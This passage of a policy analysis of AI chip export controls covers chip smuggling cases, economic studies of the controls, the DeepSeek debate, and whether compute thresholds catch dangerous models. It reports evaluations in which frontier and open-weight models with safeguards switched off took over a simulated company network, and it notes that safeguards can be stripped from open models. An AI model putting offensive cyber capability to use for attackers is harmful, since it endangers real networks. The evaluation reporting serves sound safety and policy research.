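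The official investigation has been slow. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and inspected Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took the lead. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that same June. Yet Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the two departments described their investigation publicly on 17 November 2026 but announced no charges against Megaspeed.

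Later that month BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). A former White House official doubted the listing would do much to stop the company from obtaining chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware disagrees in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, because other rules already cover those chips and the listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence.

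Serial numbers provided more direct evidence. On 27 November Bloomberg reported that, according to Chinese documents, a system of 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced the serial numbers to a system it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte did not name the customer, would not say whether it had dealt with Megaspeed, and had required written assurances against diversion. The trace depended on reporters obtaining documents that listed the serial numbers, almost a year after the shipment, whereas a register could make such checks routine.

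A successful prosecution can establish that a smuggling route existed, how it worked and roughly how many chips took it, but not what share of smugglers use it. The government says it has charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations, but the detection rate is unknown. The cases are also skewed toward people and companies in the United States, because American investigators can reach them more easily than a broker in Shenzhen.

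The total also depends heavily on two large cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for nearly 90 per cent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. If the Supermicro indictment had come a few months later, the list would have included about half as much computing power, even though the amount of smuggling would have been the same.

### When an accurate count misleads

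Even an exact count of the chips smuggled into China could be a poor guide to the country's access to computing power, because whether a chip counts as diverted depends on the law, which keeps changing.

The H200 is the clearest example of how a rule change can reduce diversion without reducing the number of chips that reach China. The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on the same day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to selected customers in China. Licensed exporters can now lawfully sell the model that the defendants allegedly smuggled. If smugglers took 50,000 H200s to China in one year, and the next year smuggling stopped and licensed exporters sold 150,000 there, diversion would fall to zero while Chinese buyers received three times as many chips.

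Tighter rules can increase smuggling. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Chinese companies had already imported almost $18 billion of them legally. The Financial Times found that smugglers sold over $1 billion of restricted AI chips in China between April and July. Epoch AI thinks changes in the rules partly explain why smuggling increased in 2025. China's total access to chips may therefore have fallen even as smuggling increased, though the comparison is uncertain because many of the smuggled chips were much more powerful than the H20.

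Remote access creates a larger gap. In a letter of 15 November 2026, described by MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Many cloud companies in South-East Asia, including Megaspeed, have provided such access to Chinese customers, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. Epoch AI leaves remote access out of its estimate and in April 2026 described it as generally permitted. BIS has restricted it since November.

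At Megaspeed, rental could matter more than the missing chips. Alibaba is reportedly its largest customer. If Chinese companies rented most of the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found in place, those chips gave them more computing power than the 50,000 unaccounted for would have, assuming a similar mix of chip models. An inspector checking only for diversion would have recorded the 86,000 as a success.

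### Who used the chips

Even a full account of smuggling and rental would measure access to chips, not misuse. Diverting a chip breaks the law, but its new owner may use it to recommend films, design household appliances or guide missiles. The buyer in the $120 million Malaysian case was reportedly an electrical appliance company. Epoch AI's evidence on resale comes from sellers and transactions rather than final users, and resellers have little reason to ask what customers plan to do with the chips. US attorney Nicholas Ganjei called the chips "integral to modern military applications" when he announced Operation Gatekeeper, but this describes their possible uses rather than how these buyers used them.

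Grunewald and Fist cite some evidence of military demand. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military and government bodies had acquired Nvidia chips despite the ban, and an earlier study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found military buyers obtaining American chips. Grunewald and Fist also doubt that BIS, with its present resources, could find out whether smuggled chips were supporting secret state projects. This evidence does not show what share of all smuggled chips went to the military.

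Even a small share could matter. One per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate is 6,600 H100-equivalents, nearly nine times the computing power that a Chinese company may now rent from a foreign data centre without a licence. A military laboratory might also outbid other customers when chips are scarce, in which case a crackdown that halved smuggling could leave the appliance makers short of chips without affecting the laboratory.

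## Studies of trade, firms and Chinese AI capability

Economists have studied lawful trade and the companies involved, using customs records, accounts and patents. Their work comes closest to a causal claim about export controls because it tries to estimate what would have happened without them. But most of it measures compliance or access to goods, and some measures how Chinese companies fared or how much they invented, all of which are several steps removed from misuse. Evidence on capability comes mainly from comparing AI models, and it is hard to tell how much of any difference the controls caused.

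### Exports to China

The usual method is difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group that a policy affected with the change in a similar group that it did not affect:

estimated effect = change in affected group − change in unaffected group

Suppose US exports of controlled chips to China fall by 10 per cent after a new rule, while exports of uncontrolled chips to China rise by 15 per cent. A before-and-after comparison would put the rule's effect at a fall of 10 percentage points. But if exports of controlled chips would otherwise have grown as fast as those of uncontrolled chips, the rule reduced their growth by 25 percentage points. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and the estimate is reliable only if it holds.

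Working at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) applied an extended version of the method in *Throwing sand in the chips*. They used data on monthly exports by the United States, the European Union, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan between January 2017 and August 2024. The data covered 32 customs categories of chips, chipmaking equipment and wafers, the thin discs on which factories build chips. They studied four rounds of US controls between June 2020 and November 2023 but left out additions to the Entity List.

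The study compares controlled semiconductor products going to China with two other groups. It uses uncontrolled semiconductor products going to China to account for a general slump in Chinese trade, and controlled products going to other countries to account for a worldwide slump in those products. It measures access to goods, which is one step below compliance.

| Exports to China | Estimated change |
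|---|---|
| US chips | −22% to −36% |
| US equipment | No clear change |
| Other countries' chips | No clear change on average |
| Other countries' equipment | +66% |
| EU equipment | +139% |
| Singaporean equipment | +94% |
| Japanese equipment | +65% |
| Taiwanese chips | −26% |
| Taiwanese equipment | −38% |

The smaller figure for US chips comes from the model that Bonnet and colleagues prefer, which includes months with no trade. That figure's standard error implies a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 39 per cent to no change. The larger figure, from a model that uses only months with trade, is statistically stronger.

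Bonnet and colleagues also expressed the fall in exports as an equivalent export tax. They divided it by 5, a common estimate of the percentage by which exports fall when their price rises by 1 per cent, and got a tax of about 4 to 7 per cent. This is an average over broad customs categories that combine a near-ban on a few products with free trade in many others, so it seems mild for a control meant to deny China the best chips.

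Those categories make the study a poor measure of access to AI chips. One code covers all processors and controllers, including those used in washing machines. None of the 32 codes covers finished computers, so a complete AI server would not count. Nvidia's chips are also made in Taiwan, and one shipped from there to China would appear in Taiwanese statistics. The fall in Taiwanese exports may therefore be as useful a measure of access to AI chips as the American figure.

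The parallel-trends assumption is also in some doubt. Bonnet and colleagues found no sign that controlled and uncontrolled products were diverging before the rules, but they report this month-by-month check only for exports from countries other than the US. US chip exports to China had begun to fall in the second half of 2021, about a year before the main controls.

The rise in equipment exports is statistically the study's clearest result, but its cause is less certain. US equipment exports did not clearly fall, so much of the increase was probably extra demand, though some Chinese buyers may have switched from American machines to European and Japanese ones. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that Chinese firms were buying early because they expected the Netherlands and Japan to impose controls too, as both did in 2023. Chinese subsidies for new factories could also have raised demand. The estimated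 increase fell from 66 to about 37 per cent when Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in each country's demand for broader groups of products, which suggests that general demand explains part of it. The data end nine months after the last round of controls, too soon to distinguish stockpiling from a lasting change of supplier.

The main results held up when Bonnet and colleagues compared the controlled goods with all traded products instead of 32 categories, and when they allowed for other countries under the same controls. They also looked for rerouting through South-East Asia. US exports of the controlled products to the region did not clearly change, but other countries' equipment exports there rose by roughly half as much as their exports to China. Bonnet and colleagues did not trace what happened to the equipment after it reached the region.

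McKinsey's *Exploring export controls* looked at the raw totals and found no noticeable effect on US semiconductor exports to China two years after the 2022 rules. Total exports of chips, materials and equipment were about $16 billion in 2024. Because the rules covered a narrow set of products, they could have cut AI chip sales sharply without noticeably changing the total. In an invented example, if $0.8 billion of the $16 billion had been AI chips and the rules cut those sales by 90 per cent, the loss would be $720 million. If sales of everything else grew by 5 per cent, they would add $760 million, and the total would rise slightly. The total also has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much American companies would have sold without the rules.

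### American suppliers and their Chinese customers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or two related lists. It compared these suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

Within 20 days of the announcement, the suppliers' shares lost 2.5 per cent relative to what wider market movements predicted, an average of $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion across all 156. Over the next three years, their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent relative to the comparison group, while investment did not clearly change. The estimated falls in revenue and employment may be somewhat too large, because Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 suppliers whose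 largest fall in share price did not come from the first listing of a customer. They say that including these suppliers gave similar but less precise results.

These losses are costs of the policy and don't show that it worked. The study is more useful on compliance. The suppliers dropped customers on the lists, but also ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not listed, and started 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared further listings, or resale to a listed firm. Each listing therefore restricted more trade than a count of listed companies would suggest.

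Listed Chinese firms lost American suppliers but found new Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue also rose at their existing non-American suppliers. It is unclear how well the new suppliers replaced the old ones, because a Chinese maker of basic components counts the same as an American maker of advanced chips.

Listed companies' financial accounts suggest that they didn't fully replace what they lost. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. The researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They found that listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58 per cent, its employment by 33 per cent and its assets by 36 per cent. It did not significantly affect solvency, so firms generally stayed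 in business.

Those are very large effects, but only 149 of the 1,227 listed firms had enough data. A firm needed at least three years of accounts after its listing, which excludes every firm listed in 2023 or 2024, when BIS added almost 500. The requirement also excludes firms that closed or stopped reporting soon after listing, so the finding on survival is weaker than it looks. Albertson and colleagues also could not observe whether firms moved business to new, unlisted companies. If a listed firm transferred half its staff and contracts to a sister company, it would appear to have shrunk by half, although the group had lost nothing.

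### Patents as a measure of Chinese innovation

Patents are a closer measure of capability than sales, and the studies of them disagree. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of certain goods with military uses. The draft rule covered 77 customs categories, but BIS dropped 18 of them after a review. Liu and colleagues could therefore compare Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the goods BIS dropped.

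Imports of the restricted goods fell by 89.5 per cent from the United States and by 55.4 per cent overall, so other countries replaced only part of the loss. But the affected firms increased their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Their Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before, though from a low base.

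The comparison is unusually good, but BIS did not choose the 18 categories at random. It considered how useful each product was to the Chinese military and whether China could buy it elsewhere. Firms that imported the more sensitive goods may already have been in industries that Beijing wanted to build up, and Beijing's support could explain the increase. Liu and colleagues found the increase mainly among firms not owned by the state, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

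Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found the opposite for the Entity List. They compared patents filed between 2006 and 2021 by 182 listed companies and similar unlisted ones. Listing reduced both the number of patents and their quality, measured partly by citations in later patents. The fall came entirely from firms that had worked with American inventors. Firms that already had many patents lost less, and companies in fields that supplied technology to the restricted ones patented slightly more.

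Several other studies of the Entity List found an increase. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, for example, studied companies on Chinese stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022 and found that being added to the Entity List raised both patent applications and research spending. The samples may explain some of the disagreement, since a company that can sell shares and has a large research budget is better placed to respond. The way each study measures patents may also explain some of it. A firm under pressure to show progress can file many minor patents, which raises a simple count but raises a citation-based measure much less.

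Both results also concern earlier controls more than the AI-chip rules of October 2022. A rise or fall in patents is also a doubtful guide to changes in military capability. Patents make inventions public, so a firm that starts working for the army may file fewer patents even if it is inventing more.

### Measuring the gap between models

Researchers often express the gap between Chinese and American AI as a lag in months:

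lag = date a Chinese model first reaches a score − date an American model first reached it

If an American model first scored 60 per cent on a test in January and a Chinese model matched it in July, the lag is six months. The lag depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, estimates a lag of four to seven months, but only on cyber tasks, so its estimate should not be used for biology or military planning. A six-month lag is also a larger difference in ability when models are improving quickly.

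AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) judged that Chinese and American models were fairly evenly matched on standard tests and that the controls had not seriously slowed Chinese progress. Eye on China's newsletter article *Where Are They Now* (2026) saw no significant gap between the best Chinese and American models, at least at first sight. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that controls alone would largely fail to slow Chinese AI.

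Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power, which implies a total of roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting chips rented abroad. Computing power affects how many people can use a model as well as how good it is. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek had to restrict access to one of its models in early 2025, presumably because it was short of chips. An executive at Tencent's cloud business suggested that scarce chips could slow the adoption of AI. However, media reports suggested that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips might be idle, many of them in badly run data centres.

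Such a shortage could limit misuse by some users more than by others. A company serving millions of customers needs far more chips to run a model than an intelligence agency with a few hundred analysts does. A control that made Chinese chatbots slow and expensive might barely affect the agency, even if it used the same model as the chatbots.

### The dispute over DeepSeek

The argument about whether the controls limited Chinese capability centres on DeepSeek. In December 2024 the company reported training a model about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, for $5.6 million. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), this challenged assumptions about the resources advanced AI needs, and technology shares fell sharply after DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model.

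Critics took this as evidence that the controls had failed or even backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers with few chips were learning to use them more efficiently.

Defenders of export controls cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is good evidence that the controls hindered DeepSeek, but it does not show how much better its models would have been with more chips.

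Defenders also stress the delay between a rule and its effect. DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Nvidia's H800 and the $5.6 million covered only the final training run. The H800's connections ran at half the speed that the 2022 rule allowed, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, so Chinese companies could buy it lawfully until November 2023. A model trained on H800s is evidence that the 2022 rule had a large loophole, but much weaker evidence about the 2023 rule.

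Even an export control with no loopholes would take time to work, because companies keep the chips they already have. Suppose a Chinese and an American company each own 10,000 chips when a complete ban begins, and the American company doubles its stock every year. The Chinese company would have half as many chips as the American one after one year, and an eighth as many after three. A comparison of their models in the first year might find almost no difference.

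The claim that the controls failed also combines two explanations. Chips may matter less than American officials thought, or they may matter a great deal but have reached China anyway. Better enforcement would help only in the second case. Three kinds of observation could help distinguish the two explanations.

| Observation | Chips matter less than expected | Chips got through | The shortage takes time |
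|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs' computing power, compared with American labs' | Much lower | Fairly close | Close at first, then much lower |
| Price of renting the same chip in China, compared with abroad | Little higher | Somewhat higher, but steady | Increasingly higher |
| Lag of Chinese models | Steady | Steady | Growing |

Greater efficiency is not in the table because it is consistent with all three explanations. Engineers who are short of chips will try to economise whether or not the shortage eventually holds them back. The results American companies got when they adopted DeepSeek's methods would be more useful evidence. If the same methods produced much better models on ten times as many chips, computing power would still be an advantage.

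The evidence so far is mixed. Liang's complaints suggest that chips matter, though the reports of idle chips make a general shortage less likely. DeepSeek's restrictions on access fit a shortage, but any company whose product suddenly became popular might have done the same. The delay argument has become harder to sustain the longer the best models have gone without an obvious gap between them. But its defenders can reply that smuggling and rental weakened the controls, and that the United States has since loosened them significantly, as Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* describes.

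That reply may be correct, but an argument that fits any result is hard to test. Kilcrease advises deciding in advance what would count as failure. Both sides could do that here by stating how large a lag, given a certain supply of chips, would change their minds.

### Substitution by Chinese chips

A related claim is that the controls speed up China's own chip industry. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that they led China to intensify its subsidised development, which could produce technologies that leapfrog the current ones. The studies of firms give this some support, since listed companies found new Chinese suppliers and there were many more patents on the restricted goods after the 2007 rule.

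The output figures are less clear. Bonnet and colleagues report that China's share of world semiconductor production rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023, but this covers all chips, most of which the controls did not restrict. China had also planned much of the expansion before the AI-chip rules. Its national chip fund spent about $20 billion in its first phase and began a $28 billion second phase in 2019. New factories take years to build, so those that opened in 2023 probably resulted more from these plans than from the October 2022 rules.

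AI Frontiers cites testimony by Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. China had legally imported about a million weaker Nvidia chips the year before. Lutnick's department runs the export controls, so he had some interest in giving a low figure. But Huawei had also obtained more than two million chips from Taiwan's TSMC through a shell company, which suggests that Chinese factories could not supply enough. Most of the advanced memory that Huawei's AI chips need also came from abroad.

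Eye on China gives a more impressive figure. It puts China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 41 per cent in 2025, up from less than 10 per cent in 2020. Self-sufficiency is a ratio, though:

self-sufficiency = domestic chips ÷ (domestic chips + imported chips)

A country that makes 200,000 chips and imports 1.8 million is 10 per cent self-sufficient. If imports fall to 290,000 and domestic output stays the same, the figure rises to 41 per cent. Chinese output has grown since 2020, but the self-sufficiency figure alone does not show by how much. The figure also depends on whether the calculation includes smuggled chips and whether it counts a weak domestic chip as equal to a strong foreign one.

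The two main kinds of control probably have opposite effects on Chinese chipmakers. A ban on selling AI chips to China gives them a protected market, whereas a ban on selling them chipmaking machines makes it harder to supply that market. The most important machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first such machine in 2019 if the United States had not persuaded the Netherlands to block the sale. SMIC might then have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC.

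This counterfactual is speculative, but older kinds of chip provide a rough comparison. China could freely buy the machines to make them, and its producers expanded so much that Western firms became reluctant to invest. The same government subsidised production of both older and advanced chips, but production of older chips did much better. Advanced chips are also harder to make, so the controls don't account for the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that restrictions on machines held back Chinese production of advanced chips, even if restrictions on the chips themselves encouraged it.

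The two effects will now be harder to separate because Beijing also restricts the trade. Lutnick said in April 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, although Washington now allowed it, because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them. A rise in self-sufficiency after January 2026, when Beijing ordered the imports blocked, may therefore reflect Chinese policy as much as American controls.

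## How much compute misuse needs, and whether thresholds find dangerous models

Chip controls and training thresholds can reduce misuse only if misusers need more computing power than the rules leave available to them. The amount they need varies greatly with the type of misuse. A model running on one old chip can write thousands of fraudulent emails, while only the newest models from a few companies can reliably complete the hardest simulated cyber attacks.

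### Fraud and propaganda on old chips

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) of RAND estimated the computing power an attacker would need for four kinds of digital fraud, extortion and propaganda. He based the scale of each on past events and worked out what AI models would have to produce to replicate it. He measured text in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

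| Campaign | What the models produce | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, based on a 2015 fraud against Ubiquiti Networks | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens, and two images | 15–30 days |
| Disinformation, based on Twitter bots that posted about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days |
| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | One spoken reply to 2–10 seconds of speech | 1–2 seconds |
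| Fake nude images for blackmail, based on the DeepNude app | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |

Puri ran popular open-weight models on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. He recorded how many operations each piece of text, image or speech took, and how much data the chip moved to and from its memory. The attacker's chips have to be fast enough to finish on time:

speed needed = total operations for all items ÷ time available

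He then drew random values for the number of items, their length, the size of the model and the time allowed, much as Grunewald and Fist did for smuggling. He kept the middle 95 per cent of the results, then multiplied the top of each range by ten to allow for work he had not modelled, such as researching victims online, and divided the bottom by ten to allow for more efficient software.

A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, was enough for a large part of each campaign's estimated range. Ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for all four campaigns. US export controls cover neither chip, and Puri says a buyer could get ten V100s on eBay for thousands of dollars.

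A rough calculation shows why the disinformation campaign needs so little compute. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. A model with 30 billion parameters, the largest size Puri considered, would need 6 × 10^17 operations to write 100,000 posts of 100 tokens. Over 15 days that is about 460 billion operations per second, or 3 per cent of a V100's top speed on 32-bit numbers.

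Puri also examined whether regulators could simply lower their limits. He estimated the total computation behind five ordinary uses of AI.

| Ordinary use | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls for 20 call-centre workers, 8 hours | 10–100 |
| Screening emails for phishing at a firm of 1,000 people, 8 hours | 100–1,000 |
| Recognising objects from a self-driving car, 4 hours | 10,000–100,000 |
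| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 1 million–10 million |

Puri concluded that each of these needed more computation than any of the campaigns. His figures contradict this for at least the first two. At two operations per parameter per token, his assumptions imply between 1,000 and 750,000 trillion operations for the phishing campaign and between 10,000 and 600,000 trillion for the disinformation campaign. His estimate for email screening is also too low. He assumed 1,000 employees with 100 emails each and 100 tokens per email, which makes 10 million tokens, but he used 800,000.

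His policy conclusion still holds, because it requires only that harmful and ordinary uses overlap in how much compute they need. A compute limit low enough to stop the phishing campaign would also stop the protein research. Limiting the speed of chips wouldn't solve this either, since an attacker with a few weeks to spare can run a slower chip for longer.

The simulation estimates what the software would cost to run but doesn't test whether the campaigns would succeed. Puri considered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and accepts that nobody has fully shown that they are good enough, though he cites some evidence that they may be. In one experiment, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on politics than a human control group. In another, people recognised fake faces from a small model only about 60 per cent of the time. But he assumed that the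 phisher already had access to company email accounts, and getting that access may be the hardest part of the fraud.

None of the four campaigns involves a biological weapon or an advanced cyber attack. Puri also accepts that restricting computing power could limit drone swarms and mass surveillance, where more chips do allow more harm.

His historical cases also cast doubt on how much compute rules could achieve. Fraudsters took more than $46 million from Ubiquiti in 2015, years before language models could write a convincing email. Denying AI to such a group might raise its labour costs without preventing much of the loss.

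### Simulated attacks on a company network

Advanced cyber attacks are a better case for controlling the most capable models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first to finish.

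| Model and release date | Weights | Average steps completed | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Closed | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Open | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 attempts |

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

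AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 jointly. Kimi K3, which its Chinese developer planned to release with open weights, took over the whole network about three months after the first closed model did, though less often. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, which gives only a very rough estimate of its ability. But if its true chance of success were 10 per cent, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

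Real networks would probably be harder to attack than The Last Ones. CAISI (2026) notes that it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the goal. The model also starts with access to the network. CAISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems.

Kimi K3 was much further behind on writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of software flaws. CAISI gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The most capable models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

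AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open models lag the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. It adds that this result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview made.

How much a model helps a misuser also depends on its safeguards. AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards for the Kimi K3 comparison, but ordinary customers would face them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and users can often remove safeguards from open-weight models. A criminal may therefore get more help from an open-weight model that is six months behind than from the best closed one.

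These tests suggest that keeping the most capable models away from attackers could deny them some abilities for a matter of months. They don't show how much harm attackers would do if they had those models. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, sceptics point out that no catastrophe followed the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

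### A laboratory trial with novices

Biological attacks are the hardest of these harms to study safely. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped beginners with related laboratory skills. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants worked separately for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The final product was a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

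The main test was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

AI may still have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, though this difference also narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also reached more of the intermediate steps. Pooling results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62.

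The result is uncertain partly because few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. The actual rate was much lower, so the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result therefore rules out a very large benefit for these beginners, but not a substantial one.

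The result contrasts with written tests, where AISI finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering questions about laboratory problems. In the trial, models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Beginners may not recognise a wrong answer, and videos may teach cell handling better than text does.

Participants could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety filters that normally block some requests, which gave them an advantage over real misusers. But they were novices with four hours of AI training, and models have improved since the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do.

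The trial compared beginners using frontier models to beginners without AI, so it cannot show whether a smaller model, below any compute threshold, would have helped just as much. It does suggest that keeping mid-2025 frontier models from beginners like these would have prevented few successes at the core tasks.

### The threshold as a diagnostic test

A training-compute threshold works like a medical screening test. A regulator uses training compute, which is easy to measure, to decide which models to examine for danger, which is not. A false negative is a dangerous model below the threshold, and a false positive is a harmless model above it:

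false negative rate = dangerous models below threshold ÷ all dangerous models

false positive rate = harmless models above threshold ÷ all harmless models

Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a threshold flags 30 models, including seven of the dangerous ones. It misses the other three, a false negative rate of 30 per cent. It also flags 23 of the 190 harmless models, a false positive rate of only 12 per cent, but because dangerous models are rare, more than three quarters of the flagged models are harmless. Raising the threshold would flag fewer harmless models but could also miss more dangerous ones.

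Real models are harder to sort this way because few have both a published estimate of training compute and a relevant test result. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3's training compute can be estimated with a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training text. DeepSeek said that each token used 37 billion parameters and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

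| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 × 10^21 | Much weaker than GPT-4 | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | Could not do AISI's expert-level cyber tasks | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | About 3.3 × 10^24 | About as good as GPT-4 | No |
| Small open models in Puri's persuasion evidence | Below 10^25 | More persuasive than a human control group | No |

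The entry for GPT-4's cyber ability follows from AISI's finding that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. GPT-4 is therefore a false positive if danger means the ability to do such tasks, while the small open models are false negatives if it means the ability to write persuasive propaganda.

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 have similar general ability, but only GPT-4 exceeds the threshold. If similar general ability means similar danger, the threshold misclassifies one of them however a regulator defines danger. It misses DeepSeek-V3 if models of that ability are dangerous, and wrongly flags GPT-4 if they are not.

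The table's four rows are too few to estimate an error rate. The table also omits the models that did best on The Last Ones, which a regulator would most want to classify, because AISI and CAISI did not publish training compute alongside their cyber results.

### Why capability and training compute come apart

Better algorithms are the most general reason a compute threshold can miss dangerous models. Puri examined more than 5,000 open language models and found that the size needed for an average score of 35 per cent across six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Developers may have tuned some models to the tests, which would exaggerate the improvement. Still, if the computation needed for a dangerous ability fell tenfold, from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a model with that ability would move from above the EU's threshold to below it.

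OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about six months after GPT-4.5 and was more capable, but Epoch AI estimates that it probably took less computing power to train. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training, which improve a model's reasoning. A threshold set between the two models' training compute would have required a review of GPT-4.5 but not of the more capable GPT-5.

A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, then trains a 7-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens of its outputs. Training the small model takes about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold, but the small model gains some of the large one's ability. A regulator who counted only the small model's training compute would leave out the compute used to develop that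 ability in the large model.

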